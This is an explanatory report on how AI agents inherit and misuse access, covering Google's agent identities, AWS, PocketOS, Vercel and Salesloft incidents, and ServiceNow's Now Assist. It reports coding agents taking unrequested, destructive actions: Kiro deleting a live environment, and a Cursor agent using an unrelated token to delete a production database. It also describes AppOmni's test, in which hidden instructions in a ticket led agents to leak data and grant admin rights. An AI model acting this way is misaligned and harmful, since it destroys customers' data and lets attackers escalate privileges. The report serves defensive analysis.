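As far as Google's documentation shows, the default identity has not changed. In an August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents still use the Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the developer selects another identity. Google now recommends a newer option, agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity. In September, developers still had to request it with an explicit setting, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. The entries for 9 to 23 November in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no change to the default.

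| Identity | Who sets it up | Access at the start | Which agents share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | Google, automatically | All Cloud Storage files in the project, chat sessions, memories and model endpoints | Every agent in the project that uses the default |
| Custom service account | The customer | Whatever the customer grants | Any agents the customer assigns to it |
| Agent identity | Google, at the developer's request | Calling models, writing logs, and the agent's own sessions and memories | None |

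With a custom service account, the customer can choose the agent's permissions. An administrator creates the account, gives it a role for using the platform, and adds any other permissions the agent's code requires, such as the right to read one bucket. A developer needs an additional role to deploy an agent under that account. Unlike the default arrangement, this gives the administrator some control over who can pass those rights to an agent.

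A custom account's access still depends on the administrator's choices. Google suggests starting the account with a predefined platform role, but warns elsewhere that predefined roles often contain more permissions than customers need. Several agents can also share a custom account, which could then accumulate more access than the service agent it replaced.

With agent identity, each agent starts with less access and can reach only its own sessions and memories, so the route that Shparaga and Hasson found would no longer expose other agents' conversations by default. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs record both the agent and the user. According to Google Cloud's *agent identity*, other principals cannot impersonate these identities and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them.

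Google also binds an agent identity's tokens to the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen token should not work elsewhere. This would hinder an attacker who extracts the credentials, as Unit 42 did, but malicious code running inside the agent could still use the agent's access. Developers can turn the binding off, though Google strongly discourages it.

Customers can also recreate the old problem by granting a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once. Google recommends this only for common needs, such as logging and access to models, and advises granting data access to agents individually. However, a hurried administrator could use the same command to give every agent access to data.

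### An account without an obvious owner

The default service agent has no obvious owner inside the customer's organisation. Its address contains the project's number and a Google domain, but no person's or team's name. Google defined the role, so nobody at the customer chose its permissions. The developer who deployed the agent may not know which account it uses. The project's access page hides the account unless an administrator ticks a box to include roles that Google granted, which may be why Shparaga and Hasson call these identities "invisible".

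The customer can still change the account's access. If an agent needs more than the default role provides, Google instructs the administrator to add roles to the service agent. In a hypothetical project with ten agents on the default account, a role added to let one of them read a sales database would let the other nine read it too. The administrator would have to check all ten before revoking that role, even if only one team had asked for it. Removing Google's original role would be riskier, since it could stop every agent that depends on it.

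When a developer leaves and the company disables their account, an agent that uses the default service agent can keep running with the same access, unlike one that runs on the developer's own account. The departure is therefore unlikely to prompt a review of the agent's access.

Agent identity solves part of this problem by showing which agent acted, but Google's steps for creating an identity don't include naming a person responsible for the agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID uses sponsors for this. Administrators can find agents that still use the default account because Google's API returns the name of the account each agent uses, but they have to look elsewhere to learn who asked for an agent and whether anyone still needs it.

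## Kiro and PocketOS: coding agents with a developer's access

A coding agent on a developer's computer often has no setting that determines whose permissions it uses, unlike agents in Copilot Studio and Vertex AI. It runs commands under the developer's login, and the developer has usually signed in to a cloud provider already. When the agent runs the provider's command-line program, the program sends the developer's credentials with the request, as it would if the developer had typed the command. The agent inherits the developer's session, including rights that the developer rarely uses.

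The agent can usually also read any keys stored in files on the same computer. In December 2025, an agent with an engineer's permissions reportedly deleted part of a live service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four months later, an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database with a key it had found in a file. Programmers call a live system "production" and a copy kept for testing "staging".

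### The interruption at AWS

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and that its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account.

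An environment is the set of cloud resources that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a routine fix in testing, but customers of a live service cannot use it until the new copy works. The affected service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS spending, in one of Amazon's two Regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China, according to the company's statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

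The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools.

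Amazon rejected this account in a published reply, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or a manual action. On AWS, a role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson also said that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

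Amazon says the event was extremely limited, affected none of its computing, storage, database or AI services, and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in a later statement to the site it mentioned safeguards introduced after "these events". Perhaps something did go wrong with Amazon Q Developer in a system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS's service to customers.

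AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. The public evidence therefore consists of anonymous employees' recollections and statements from AWS, which sells the tool. Neither side disputes that an AI tool was involved or that the engineer's permissions were broad, but they disagree about which one caused the interruption.

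### User error or an agent's decision

Amazon is right about the role. An engineer with that role could have deleted the same environment with one mistaken command.

But the role explains only why the deletion was possible. According to the employees, Kiro itself chose to delete the live environment. An engineer who understood what depended on the environment might have tried a smaller repair first, though a tired engineer might not have. One incident can't show whether agents choose drastic remedies more often than people do. That requires controlled tests, such as those of whether agents pick more powerful tools than they need. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes, but it published no figures, so its remark doesn't settle the question either.

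Amazon's point about authorisation implies that either an engineer approved Kiro's request to make the deletion, or somebody had configured Kiro not to request approval. Amazon doesn't specify which, but the senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests the second.

Kiro does ask for approval by default, but for fewer actions than "any action" implies. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, which Amazon updated in August 2026, the agent needs approval before it runs a command. However, it starts in a mode called Autopilot, which applies changes to files immediately. Developers can also list trusted commands that run without approval, and a single asterisk in the list trusts every command. The software compares only the beginning of a command with the list, so a developer who trusts everything starting with "npm", a common programming tool, might also let through a longer command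 that ends with a deletion. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes a newer system that replaces this matching with separate rules for each type of operation, including outright prohibitions.

These descriptions were written after the incident. An October 2025 copy of AWS's *Built-in Tools*, which covers the command-line version of Amazon Q Developer, describes a similar arrangement, in which the tool asked for permission before running shell commands or calling AWS unless the user had configured it to allow them. It is therefore plausible that Kiro also asked by default in December, and equally plausible that an engineer had turned off these requests.

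Even if an engineer approved the deletion, that would not have replaced the missing second approval. A second reviewer is useful because they didn't propose the change and may notice what its author overlooked. An engineer who asks an agent for a fix and accepts its suggestion is the only person involved. If AWS's usual rule covered only changes that engineers wrote themselves, an agent working in an engineer's session could fall outside it without anyone deciding to exempt agents.

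After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and additional staff training. Companies use peer review to catch users' errors, so the new rule neither contradicts nor confirms Amazon's claim of user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. A more serious concern is what the reviewers approve. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers an agent's access to production. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, an agent could still make many unreviewed changes in that time. Reviewing each destructive change would be slower, but a second person would have seen this deletion before it happened.

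If the role Kiro was using had lacked the right to delete the production environment, AWS would have refused the request, whatever the approval settings were. Engineers sometimes need to delete environments, so in practice the agent probably needs a narrower role than the engineer's. Amazon's *Security considerations* for Kiro warns users of the command-line version not to switch off confirmations in production, and recommends credentials with minimal permissions for anyone who switches them off elsewhere. It also tells users that they are responsible for everything Kiro does, which is essentially the position Amazon took about its own engineer.

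A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. The dispute suggests that Amazon's staff may describe this kind of event differently from how the company describes it publicly, but these were different failures and don't show what happened in December.

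### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

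According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which lets programs send the company instructions. The request deleted the production volume and the backups stored on it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

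The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026, though some sources date it to the 25th. Crane wrote on a Saturday about the previous afternoon, and refers to 23 April as "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th. Crane's post appeared on the 25th, which probably explains the later date.

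Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what Crane calls a confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. These details all rest on the agent's own explanation. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, in reply to a question that already implies fault, and it can be fluent but wrong about what caused the action.

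The central facts have better support. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but doesn't explain how Railway knows this and may be repeating Crane. Only Crane says that the file holding the token was unrelated to the task. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

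The agent also cited a rule in its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, which was a request to a hosting company's API and not a command to git, a program that tracks versions of code. A sensible employee would still have understood the rule's purpose. Crane concludes more broadly that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Crane doesn't specify whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it was, the user would have seen a command to delete a volume whose name was a long string of letters and digits, with nothing in the name to identify it as production.

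### What the token allowed

Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known that the token, made for routine work on domains, could also delete volumes. Railway gave no warning of this when the token was created. Crane describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it has unrestricted access, and says customers cannot limit tokens by operation, environment or resource.

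Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist. Railway's *Public API* lists three types that customers can create in the dashboard. An account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace token gives access to everything in one workspace, and a project token works only in a single environment of a single project. The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which type to pick, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

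So Crane was mistaken about environments and resources but right about operations, since Railway's documentation lists no dashboard token that a customer can restrict to domains. On Railway's forum, 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but not rename them. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains in production, where its customers were. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of the company's other projects, but the agent could apparently still have used it to delete the same volume, and the database with it.

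A token restricted to domain operations would have prevented this loss, but Railway's dashboard did not offer one. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token, and someone replied that tokens should inherit their user's access to the workspace, so a customer could invite a second user with a lesser role. PocketOS could perhaps have approximated a domain-only token by creating its token from such an account, if Railway had a role that could manage domains but not delete volumes. A token limited to staging would also have protected the production volume, but it could not have managed production domains.

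A workspace token would have been little better than the account token. Railway's *Access groups*, which explains how companies can limit employees to certain projects, warns that a workspace token acts as the workspace and not as a person, so those limits don't apply to it. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to admin access and to share it only with people they would make admins.

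### Safeguards for people only

Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately, without confirmation. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned at the time that the operation would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". A developer writing a script might read that warning, but the API would still carry out a request from an agent that had not read it.

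Railway's staff had encountered the same gap shortly before. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the dashboard. The customer doesn't appear to blame an agent, and a person or an ordinary script could have lost data in the same way. That supports an argument like Amazon's, that the weakness existed regardless of the tool. But agents make the gap more dangerous because they tend to work through the API, where volume deletions lacked the dashboard's safeguard.

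PocketOS got its data back. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane wrote on Monday 27 April that Railway's chief executive had reported a successful recovery. Abdelwahab also says the customer was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but doesn't explicitly say which copy Railway used for the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than Crane's first post suggested, though several small businesses spent a weekend without their records.

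Other Railway customers can't count on the same recovery. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad described an accidental command that erased part of a production database, cited the PocketOS recovery, and asked Railway to escalate the case. A reply said the situation was completely different and lacked the same safeguards.

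Railway changed the API within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API can be undone for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each type of token can access. The first two changes limit the damage from a deletion but don't change the token's permissions. An agent that found a similar token today could still take a company's database offline, but the company would have two days to restore it.

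### A live session and a stored key

At AWS, the agent's access depended on the engineer's role, which was too broad but which AWS knew about and could change. If an administrator had narrowed the role, the agent's access would have narrowed too. Anyone who reviewed the role could have seen that it included the right to delete the environment.

The token at PocketOS was harder to find. It remained valid after the work on domains was done, and would have stayed valid until somebody deleted it. The agent's task was in staging, but it could reach production because it could read the file and Railway accepted the token there. Nobody at PocketOS granted the agent access to the production volume, but its effective authority included that access from the moment it could open the file. A reviewer who looked only at the company's users and their roles would have missed the token, and one who found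 it might have believed, as Crane did, that it was only for domains. Sometimes an outside company holds the token, as in the case of Context.ai and Vercel.

Crane could have prevented the loss by deleting the token after finishing the domain work, or by storing it where the agent couldn't read it. Either step would have required remembering a token that was causing no trouble. Railway could have offered a token limited to managing domains, which would have protected even customers who forgot about their tokens.

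In published instructions, Railway now tells agents that need access to its platform never to write tokens into source code and to choose the narrowest token that will do the job. When an agent connects from an editor through Railway's MCP server, it uses OAuth, and its user picks which workspaces or projects to share. The access tokens expire within an hour. Abdelwahab says the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but this holds only while the agent uses those tools. The PocketOS agent reached the API without them, and an agent could still do so with a token left on the disk.

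Railway recommends that a coding agent on the user's own machine use the command-line program after the user signs in through a browser. This avoids leaving a token that was made for one purpose forgotten in a file. But the agent then works in the user's session, apparently with all the user's access, much as Kiro did at AWS. If the user is an administrator who can delete production volumes, the agent probably can too.

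## Context.ai and Vercel: access that outlived the product it was granted to

The token that the PocketOS agent found was in a file on its user's own machine, where somebody could have searched for it. When an employee connects an outside company's agent to a work account, the vendor usually keeps the token on its own servers, where the employer cannot look. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems with the help of such a token. The token belonged to AI Office Suite, an agent product that a small company called Context.ai had shut down the month before. A human stole and used the token without any involvement from the agents, but it existed because the agents needed access.

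### From a sign-up to customers' passwords

According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company released AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a self-service consumer product whose agents helped users build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted what Context.ai calls "Allow All" permissions. That account was part of Vercel's Google Workspace, the mail, calendar and document services that Google sells to organisations.

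In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment that ran the suite. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the environment. Context.ai realised only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to access the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems and listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys for other services.

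Neither company explains how the intruder used a token to take control of an account. An OAuth token doesn't normally let its holder sign in as the user. If the employee's token covered mail, the intruder could have read sign-in codes or password-reset links, but this is a guess, since the phrase "Allow All" doesn't identify the scopes. OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) reports that Context.ai's browser extension asked for read access to all of a user's Google Drive files, and attributes the break-in to the extension. But according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), the extension's Drive access came from a separate grant, with a different identifier from the one Vercel published. Neither company mentions the extension.

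How Context.ai was breached is also uncertain. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. The malware, Lumma Stealer, collects saved credentials. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link between this infection and the break-in unconfirmed, and Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware.

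Some early coverage greatly overstated how long the intrusion lasted. The first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (20 April 2026) gave the start as June 2024, 22 months before the disclosure, and labelled that date as confirmed. June 2024 was a year before Context.ai released the product. A day later, Trend Micro changed the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months.

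### How an application renews its access

Google gives an approved application an access token that expires after a limited time. It can also issue a refresh token, which the application stores and exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Google's developer documentation describes this exchange, which doesn't involve the user. An agent needs a refresh token to keep working while its user is asleep, but a user who clicks "allow" once to try something out may never hear about the access again.

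Watson (2026) of Google notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft standard, that the original OAuth specification has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Watson distinguishes two limits that a service can add. A timeout ends a refresh token if the application does not use it within a given period, while an expiry date ends the user's authorisation however often the application has used it.

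A Google refresh token can stop working after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarises Google's documentation. The user or an administrator can also revoke it, and a password change ends it if its scopes include Gmail. Trend Micro's statement that such tokens survive password changes is therefore too broad, though it may hold for a token that only allows reading documents. Google also limits each account to 100 refresh tokens per application and cancels the oldest when an application exceeds the limit. Tokens for applications still in testing usually last seven days.

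Deleting the application's registration with Google is another way to end its access. Google Cloud explains that deleting a related kind of registration revokes refresh tokens, but access tokens already issued continue to work. Zebarjadi (2025) announced in *Usability and safety updates to Google Auth Platform* that from June 2025 Google would itself delete registrations that had exchanged no tokens for six months, and that developers would have 30 days to restore them.

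Closing a product doesn't necessarily trigger any of this. A vendor that shuts down its servers may destroy its own copies of the tokens, but Google still has the grant on record and will accept a copy stolen earlier. The six-month limits don't help much either, because they run from the last exchange, and Google would presumably count an intruder's exchanges too. To renew access, the intruder would normally need the application's own secret as well as the refresh token, because Google requires web server applications to have one. Wiz mentions the possibility that the intruder obtained the application's credentials, but nobody has confirmed it. With only an access token, the intruder would have had to work quickly, before it expired.

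An expiry date would have limited how long the access lasted. Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) sets one at six months after the user's original authorisation, and refreshing the token doesn't extend it. Under that rule, a grant made when Context.ai launched the suite in June 2025 would have expired in December, before the March break-in, but one made in October would still have been valid. Neither company has disclosed when the employee signed up.

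Such a rule inconveniences people who still want the access. Watson expects interruptions to be most noticeable in applications that run in the background, such as task managers that read a user's calendar. Under the draft, services would send an application the time left on its authorisation, so that it can prompt the user to renew before the authorisation expires.

### When the product closed and when its tokens stopped working

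Context.ai says it closed the cloud environment in March 2026 "to fully deprecate the consumer product". The word "fully" suggests that the company had begun to withdraw the suite earlier, but Context.ai gives no date. Google removed the browser extension from its store on 27 March, according to The Hacker News. By 20 April, OX Security could no longer reach the website that the extension sent new users to.

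Nobody has published the date the tokens stopped working. Context.ai says the theft happened before the shutdown, but doesn't specify when, or whether, it revoked the tokens. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) reports that the suite's OAuth application was taken down after the incident, but doesn't give a date either. On 19 April, Vercel was still urging Google Workspace administrators to look for the application. Wiz told them to check whether each affected user's token was still active and, if so, to revoke the grant immediately.

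This advice suggests that some grants remained in place for weeks after the product was gone, but it doesn't show that the intruder used one in that period. Trend Micro dates the entry into the employee's Google account to March and the search through Vercel's systems to March and April. It cites the two companies for these dates, but their statements don't date either step. The intruder may have taken over the Google account before Context.ai closed anything, and would not have needed the token after that.

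Push Security (2026) says the episode probably resulted from a trial that the employee forgot about, and notes that nobody had revoked the access "from either side". That explanation is plausible, but the employee might equally have used the suite until its last day.

### Who could see the grant and who could end it

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai. A Vercel employee had granted the access, Vercel's Google settings had allowed it, and Context.ai held the token. The employee, Vercel and Context.ai could each have ended the access, but each lacked some of the information that would have given them a reason to.

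Vercel's administrators were in a fairly good position to find the grant. Google gives Workspace administrators a list of the applications that have accessed their organisation's data, and lets them trust, limit or block each one. They can also look up which users authorised an application and with what scopes, as Wiz shows. None of this would have alerted them that Context.ai was closing the product or had found an intruder. To learn that, somebody would have had to recognise the name in the list and follow the company's news. Push Security, which sells a product for controlling these connections, counts an average of 17 AI applications connected to the Google and Microsoft accounts of the organisations it observes. It believes most organisations have approved one or two, but is only guessing.

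The administrators could also have prevented the grant. Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace* explains that by default users can give any third-party application access to their Google data. Vercel may never have changed that default. Requiring approval would at least have brought the request to an administrator's attention, although a busy one might have approved it.

Context.ai knew about the break-in and which accounts had connected to its product. But a request made with a copied token goes straight to Google, so it would not appear in Context.ai's logs. Google receives a valid token and, as Arcade points out, has no independent way to tell that someone other than the vendor sent the request.

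| | What they could see | What they could revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | The application in the list of those connected to their Google account | Their own grant |
| Vercel's Google administrators | Which employees had connected the application, and its scopes | Any employee's grant, or the application's access to the whole company |
| Context.ai | Which users had connected, and the break-in on its servers | Every token it held, or the application itself |
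| Google | All grants to the application and all token exchanges | Any of the tokens, or the application |
| Vercel's customers | None of the above | Only their own passwords and keys |

Of these, Context.ai was best placed to act in March. It had found an intruder in the environment that ran the product and was about to abandon the product anyway, so revoking every token would have inconvenienced hardly anyone. It may not have realised that the tokens were at risk, since it says it linked them to the intrusion only after hearing from Vercel.

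Company procedures tend to miss this kind of access. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* warns against treating "vendors we pay" as the full list of risks and recommends ranking outside applications by what they can access rather than by what they cost. A free consumer tool may never go through the review that a paid supplier would, and it has no contract renewal to remind anyone that it exists.

The two companies emphasize different causes. Context.ai notes that Vercel's configuration "appear[s] to have allowed" the broad grant. Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai in its bulletin and doesn't discuss its own Google settings there. It declined to answer CyberScoop's questions. The accounts are compatible, since either company could have prevented the incident on its own.

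### What the intruder reached

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as sensitive, after which nobody can read the value back. Vercel has found no evidence that the intruder obtained any of those values. The intruder did obtain variables that were not marked sensitive, from what Vercel first called a limited subset of customers. Vercel encrypts these too, according to its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, but both its systems and the intruder could decrypt them.

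The marking was optional and off by default, so customers who had stored a database password without marking it were exposed. Vercel reversed the default for new variables on 20 April. It also warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not make them safe. A stolen key keeps working until somebody replaces it at the service that issued it, even if Vercel no longer stores a copy.

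Vercel searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional victims, along with some accounts that intruders had apparently compromised by other means, outside its systems. According to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* (2026), Rauch wrote that the same attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and was probably spreading malware to collect keys. Vercel has never published how many customers were affected. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the intruder had not tampered with its published software packages, which other companies build into their own websites. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

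One customer said that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked API key, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. If so, at least one stolen key was in circulation nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro rightly cautions that this is a single person's report and doesn't show that Vercel knew of the theft by then.

Somebody using the name of a criminal group, ShinyHunters, offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, including source code, access tokens and about 580 employee records. Vercel has confirmed none of this, and its bulletin doesn't mention the offer. Austin Larsen, an analyst in Google's threat intelligence group, thought the seller was probably an "imposter" using ShinyHunters' reputation. Push Security still lists employee records and several kinds of token among what the intruder took, without separating the seller's claims from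 Vercel's findings.

Other organisations may have lost data through the same product. Vercel believes the compromise of Context.ai's application potentially affected "its hundreds of users across many organizations". Context.ai says it has informed those affected but has not said how many there were, and neither company names any affected organisation other than Vercel.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

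Eight months earlier, a similar theft had affected far more companies. Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that talks to visitors on business websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used Drift's stolen OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from these Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025.

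The intruder then searched the exported records for further credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Vercel's intruder also obtained other companies' keys. So in both cases, revoking the original token could stop the first theft but could not stop the intruder from using credentials they had already found.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google's group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and the group gave the same figure to The Hacker News for *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). That count may include companies whose data the intruder could have reached but didn't take. Push Security's figure of over 1,000 also includes the victims of a break-in at another company, Gainsight, so it doesn't conflict with Google's.

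Unlike AI Office Suite, Drift was a working product with paying customers, and its access was useful to them until the theft. An audit that removed only forgotten or abandoned applications would not have removed that access. The theft had many victims because one vendor held tokens for so many companies.

That concentration also made the access quick to remove. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, so no customer had to find its own grant first. On 9 August, the intruder had also used tokens for a separate email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's investigators confirmed this on 28 August, and Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. According to Larsen and colleagues, the tokens opened only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift.

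The intruders in both cases used valid tokens directly, without needing to manipulate an agent. Arcade makes this point about Context.ai, where it finds no prompt injection and no flaw in a language model. Rauch suspects that AI helped Vercel's attacker work faster, but he bases this on the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel, which is weak evidence. Even if he is right, the AI would have been the attacker's tool, not the agent that held the access.

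According to Arcade, agents make a vendor's stored tokens more valuable. An application that does one job can ask for one kind of access, but an agent's vendor doesn't know in advance what users will request, so it tends to ask for access to mail, documents and calendars at the outset. It also stores refresh tokens so that the agent can work while the user is away. Google advises developers to request each scope only when a user first needs it, so a thief could take less from someone who had tried only one feature. Arcade sells software that requests separate scopes for each tool and gives similar reasons for doing so. It concedes that this doesn't make its own servers invincible. An intruder who copied all of a user's narrow tokens from one place would have much the same access as with a single broad token.

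## ServiceNow Now Assist: access passed between agents

Access can also move between agents when one hands part of a task to another. ServiceNow, the IT-request company, sells a set of agents called Now Assist (ServiceNow Otto in its newer documentation) that can find and recruit each other. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that text written by a user with few rights had led these agents to act with an administrator's rights.

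### How one agent finds another

According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, an agent that lacks the tool for part of its task can request help from a central component called the Orchestrator. In AppOmni's description, an engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks, and the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent when the engine needs another one. The Orchestrator can find only agents that are marked as discoverable and belong to the team for the channel where the conversation began, such as a company's help chat.

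The person who starts a task may therefore not know which agents will work on it. An administrator also doesn't have to approve each pairing, because publishing two agents to the same channel can be enough to let them work together.

### Whose rights the second agent uses

If an employee gives agent A a task and A passes part of it to agent B, B might act with the employee's rights, A's rights, or rights of its own. ServiceNow allows all three through a single choice for each agent, explained in its *Implement access control in AI agents*. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", which takes on the identity of whatever invoked it, whether a person, an automatic trigger, a workflow or another agent. The alternative is an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles.

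According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, each component passes its identity to the next. If agents A and B are both dynamic users, B receives the employee's identity. If A has its own account and B is a dynamic user, B takes on A's identity. If B has its own account, it uses that account's roles regardless of who asked. ServiceNow recommends giving an agent its own account only for a specific need, such as a task that requires more privileges than the person asking has.

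*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that giving every agent the full authority of the person who started the task violates least privilege, while limiting each agent to the access granted to its own identity may leave the work unfinished. It concludes that no widely deployed authorization system completely solves this problem for agents that delegate to each other.

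### AppOmni's test

AppOmni put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised IT tickets. The other could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. AppOmni also created a user account that could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket with instructions for agents hidden in the description.

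When the administrator had the first agent work on this ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited the second agent. The low-privileged user could then read the contents of a restricted ticket in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

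Both agents were using the administrator's rights, which covered the restricted ticket and the new one. The rule that kept the low-privileged user out of the restricted ticket still worked, but the system checked the administrator's identity instead of that user's. In this further example of the confused deputy problem, the authority came from the administrator, and the second agent supplied a tool for changing records that the first agent lacked.

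AppOmni built the set-up itself and reports no attack on a customer. It sells a product that monitors agents for this behaviour, but its account is detailed enough for an administrator to check, and much of it agrees with ServiceNow's documentation.

### Checking the settings

The table compares the defaults that AppOmni reported with what ServiceNow's own pages contain.

| Setting | Default that AppOmni reported | ServiceNow's documentation |
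|---|---|---|
| Language model | Now LLM; both it and Azure OpenAI support discovery | Gives Azure OpenAI as the default provider for agents |
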